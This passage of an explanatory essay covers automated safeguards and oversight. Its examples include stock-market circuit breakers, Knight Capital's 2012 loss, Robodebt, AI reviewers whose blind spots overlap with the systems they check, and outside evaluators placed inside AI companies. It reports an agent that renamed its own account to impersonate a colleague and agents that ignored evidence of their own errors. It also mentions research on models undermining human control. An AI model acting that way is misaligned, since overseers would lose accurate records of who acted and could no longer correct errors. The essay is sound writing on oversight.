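The pause worked although nobody yet knew what was happening. The official report took almost five months and did not identify Navinder Sarao, a British trader whom American prosecutors charged in 2015 with contributing to the crash. A fixed limit can therefore protect people well before anyone understands the failure.

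Regulators have since required circuit breakers, which stop trading automatically, at two levels:

- **The whole market:** trading generally stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% in a day, and again at 13%. At 20% it stops for the rest of the day.
- **Individual shares:** most large companies' shares cannot normally trade more than 5% above or below their average price over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the limit for 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes.

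Since July 2011, the SEC has also required brokers' systems to check orders before they reach an exchange and block any that exceed preset financial limits or look like mistakes. Each broker's chief executive must certify these controls every year.

That rule was already in force when Knight Capital, an American trading firm, nearly collapsed on 1 August 2012. According to the SEC's 2013 order, a technician had copied new code to only seven of Knight's eight servers. On the eighth, incoming orders activated a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, which kept sending out orders even after the incoming ones had been filled. In about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades and lost over $460 million. Engineers tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven working servers, but this made the problem worse.

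Knight's system sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. Knight had also set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted positions built up, but the limit was not connected to anything that could stop trading. Those positions reached about $6.65 billion, growing by an average of nearly $2.5 million per second, so a working limit might have stopped the trading almost at once. The SEC fined Knight $12 million.

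Limits like these check every order but don't improve anyone's understanding. They suit finance because a computer can measure a price or a position instantly and a short pause usually does little harm. Even so, on 24 August 2015 the rules for individual securities halted trading 1,278 times in 471 shares and funds. The halts made some funds harder to price because traders could not tell what the shares inside them were worth.

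A useful limit is harder to find for a benefits office, because no number shows that a debt is false. Centrelink could still have programmed its software to stop if too few people replied to its letters. So few people made contact in the 2015 trials that even a lenient limit would have stopped Robodebt before the full rollout.

### Machines that check machines

AI reviewers can look for errors that no fixed limit would catch. At the software company that doubled its output, they came to review most changes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) reports that in the 2025 final of a contest run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, such systems found 54 of 63 planted security flaws without human help and produced accepted repairs for 68% of those they found. They also found 18 previously unknown flaws in real software. The average cost was about $152 per task.

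This is a large gain in coverage, but a checker may share blind spots with the system it checks. Ghanem writes the share of all work that contains an undetected flaw as:

undetected flaws = average flaw rate × average miss rate + covariance

The covariance is positive if the checker tends to struggle with the same work as the builder. Suppose an AI system writes 500 easy changes and 500 hard ones, with flaws in 2% of the easy changes and 18% of the hard ones, or 100 flaws in total. The checker misses 10% of flaws in easy changes and 50% in hard ones, an average of 30%. If the two systems' mistakes were unrelated, we would expect about 30 flaws to get through. Instead, 46 do, because 90 of the 100 flaws are in the hard changes, where the checker misses more.

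An organisation can measure this by planting flaws that did not come from the builder. Here the checker would miss 30% of flaws planted evenly across the work, but 46% of the builder's own. Ghanem divides the second figure by the first to get about 1.5. A result of 1 would mean the two systems fail independently.

Buying the checker from another company may not be enough, since both companies may have trained their models on the same public code. Ghanem also cites Goel and colleagues' finding that models' errors become more alike as the models improve. Ghanem acknowledges that nobody has yet measured shared failures across AI systems that build, defend and test the same software.

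Tools that work differently can make checks independent again for the kinds of error they cover. A conventional program can search code for known faults, and a mathematical proof can show that code meets its specification. Neither method shows whether the specification is right. If the specification omits refunds, a billing program could ignore them and still pass every check. Ghanem therefore leaves three jobs to people: deciding what the system should do, answering for it, and stopping it when its internal checks may have failed.

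An AI system added to check the checker needs checking too. At some point, somebody needs evidence from outside this chain of AI systems, such as planted errors or a sample that a person examines. That person should form a view before seeing the AI's verdict, or their judgement will not be independent.

Finding an error also does not guarantee that anyone corrects it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Something flagged a problem in 31% of runs, but no response removed the error.

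In an example from outside that sample, an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner for a file location. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and waited another 81 turns for a reply. A second system reading the record might have noticed this, and Wang and colleagues think such independent judges could catch most of the errors they studied. But they looked only at failed runs, so their results do not show how often agents correct themselves.

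The method also illustrates the problem of checking the checker, because an AI model, Anthropic's Claude, annotated the runs. In 37 of the 88 runs that people had already labelled, Claude placed the start of the error earlier than the step those people considered decisive. Claude may have found causes that people missed, but part of the difference arose because people were looking for the step whose correction would have prevented the failure, which may come after the error began.

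### Outside assessors inside AI companies

An AI company that relies on its own checks also needs outsiders who can tell whether those checks work. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, would get access similar to an employee's. Anthropic compares them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* reported that six METR staff received company equipment and workspace. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

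In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays. Two of them have described their assignments:

- Six people from Apollo will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine their own alignment or human control, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
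- Transluce staff will spend six weeks reviewing how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception, as Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains.

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but OpenAI's safety pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of that promise. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reported that the limits might prevent Apollo from reaching a definite conclusion. But Apollo secured the right to explain these limits publicly, so readers should at least be able to tell an inconclusive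 result from a reassuring one.

Redactions can leave the public with a conclusion but little of the evidence for it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and list the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Redactions had mattered much less in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The subject may explain the difference, since how a company speeds up its research is an obvious trade secret.

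Anthropic says it wants outside evaluators to understand a company's systems as well as the company itself does. For the report on early 2026, each company let METR examine its most capable internal models, including the unedited reasoning the models write as they work. But seeing the evidence may not settle a question. In the October assessment, much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be read in several ways, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to interpret it.

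Embedded assessors therefore mostly expand their own understanding. Six people cannot read everything a company's AI systems produce, so they too have to sample, and everyone else has to trust their judgement of evidence that may stay secret. Assessors may also influence the company. When METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report in May, it published an updated review alongside the original and expected Anthropic to revise the public report accordingly. But METR works by agreement with the companies it assesses, whereas a bank examiner who finds inadequate controls is backed by a regulator that can order the bank to fix them.
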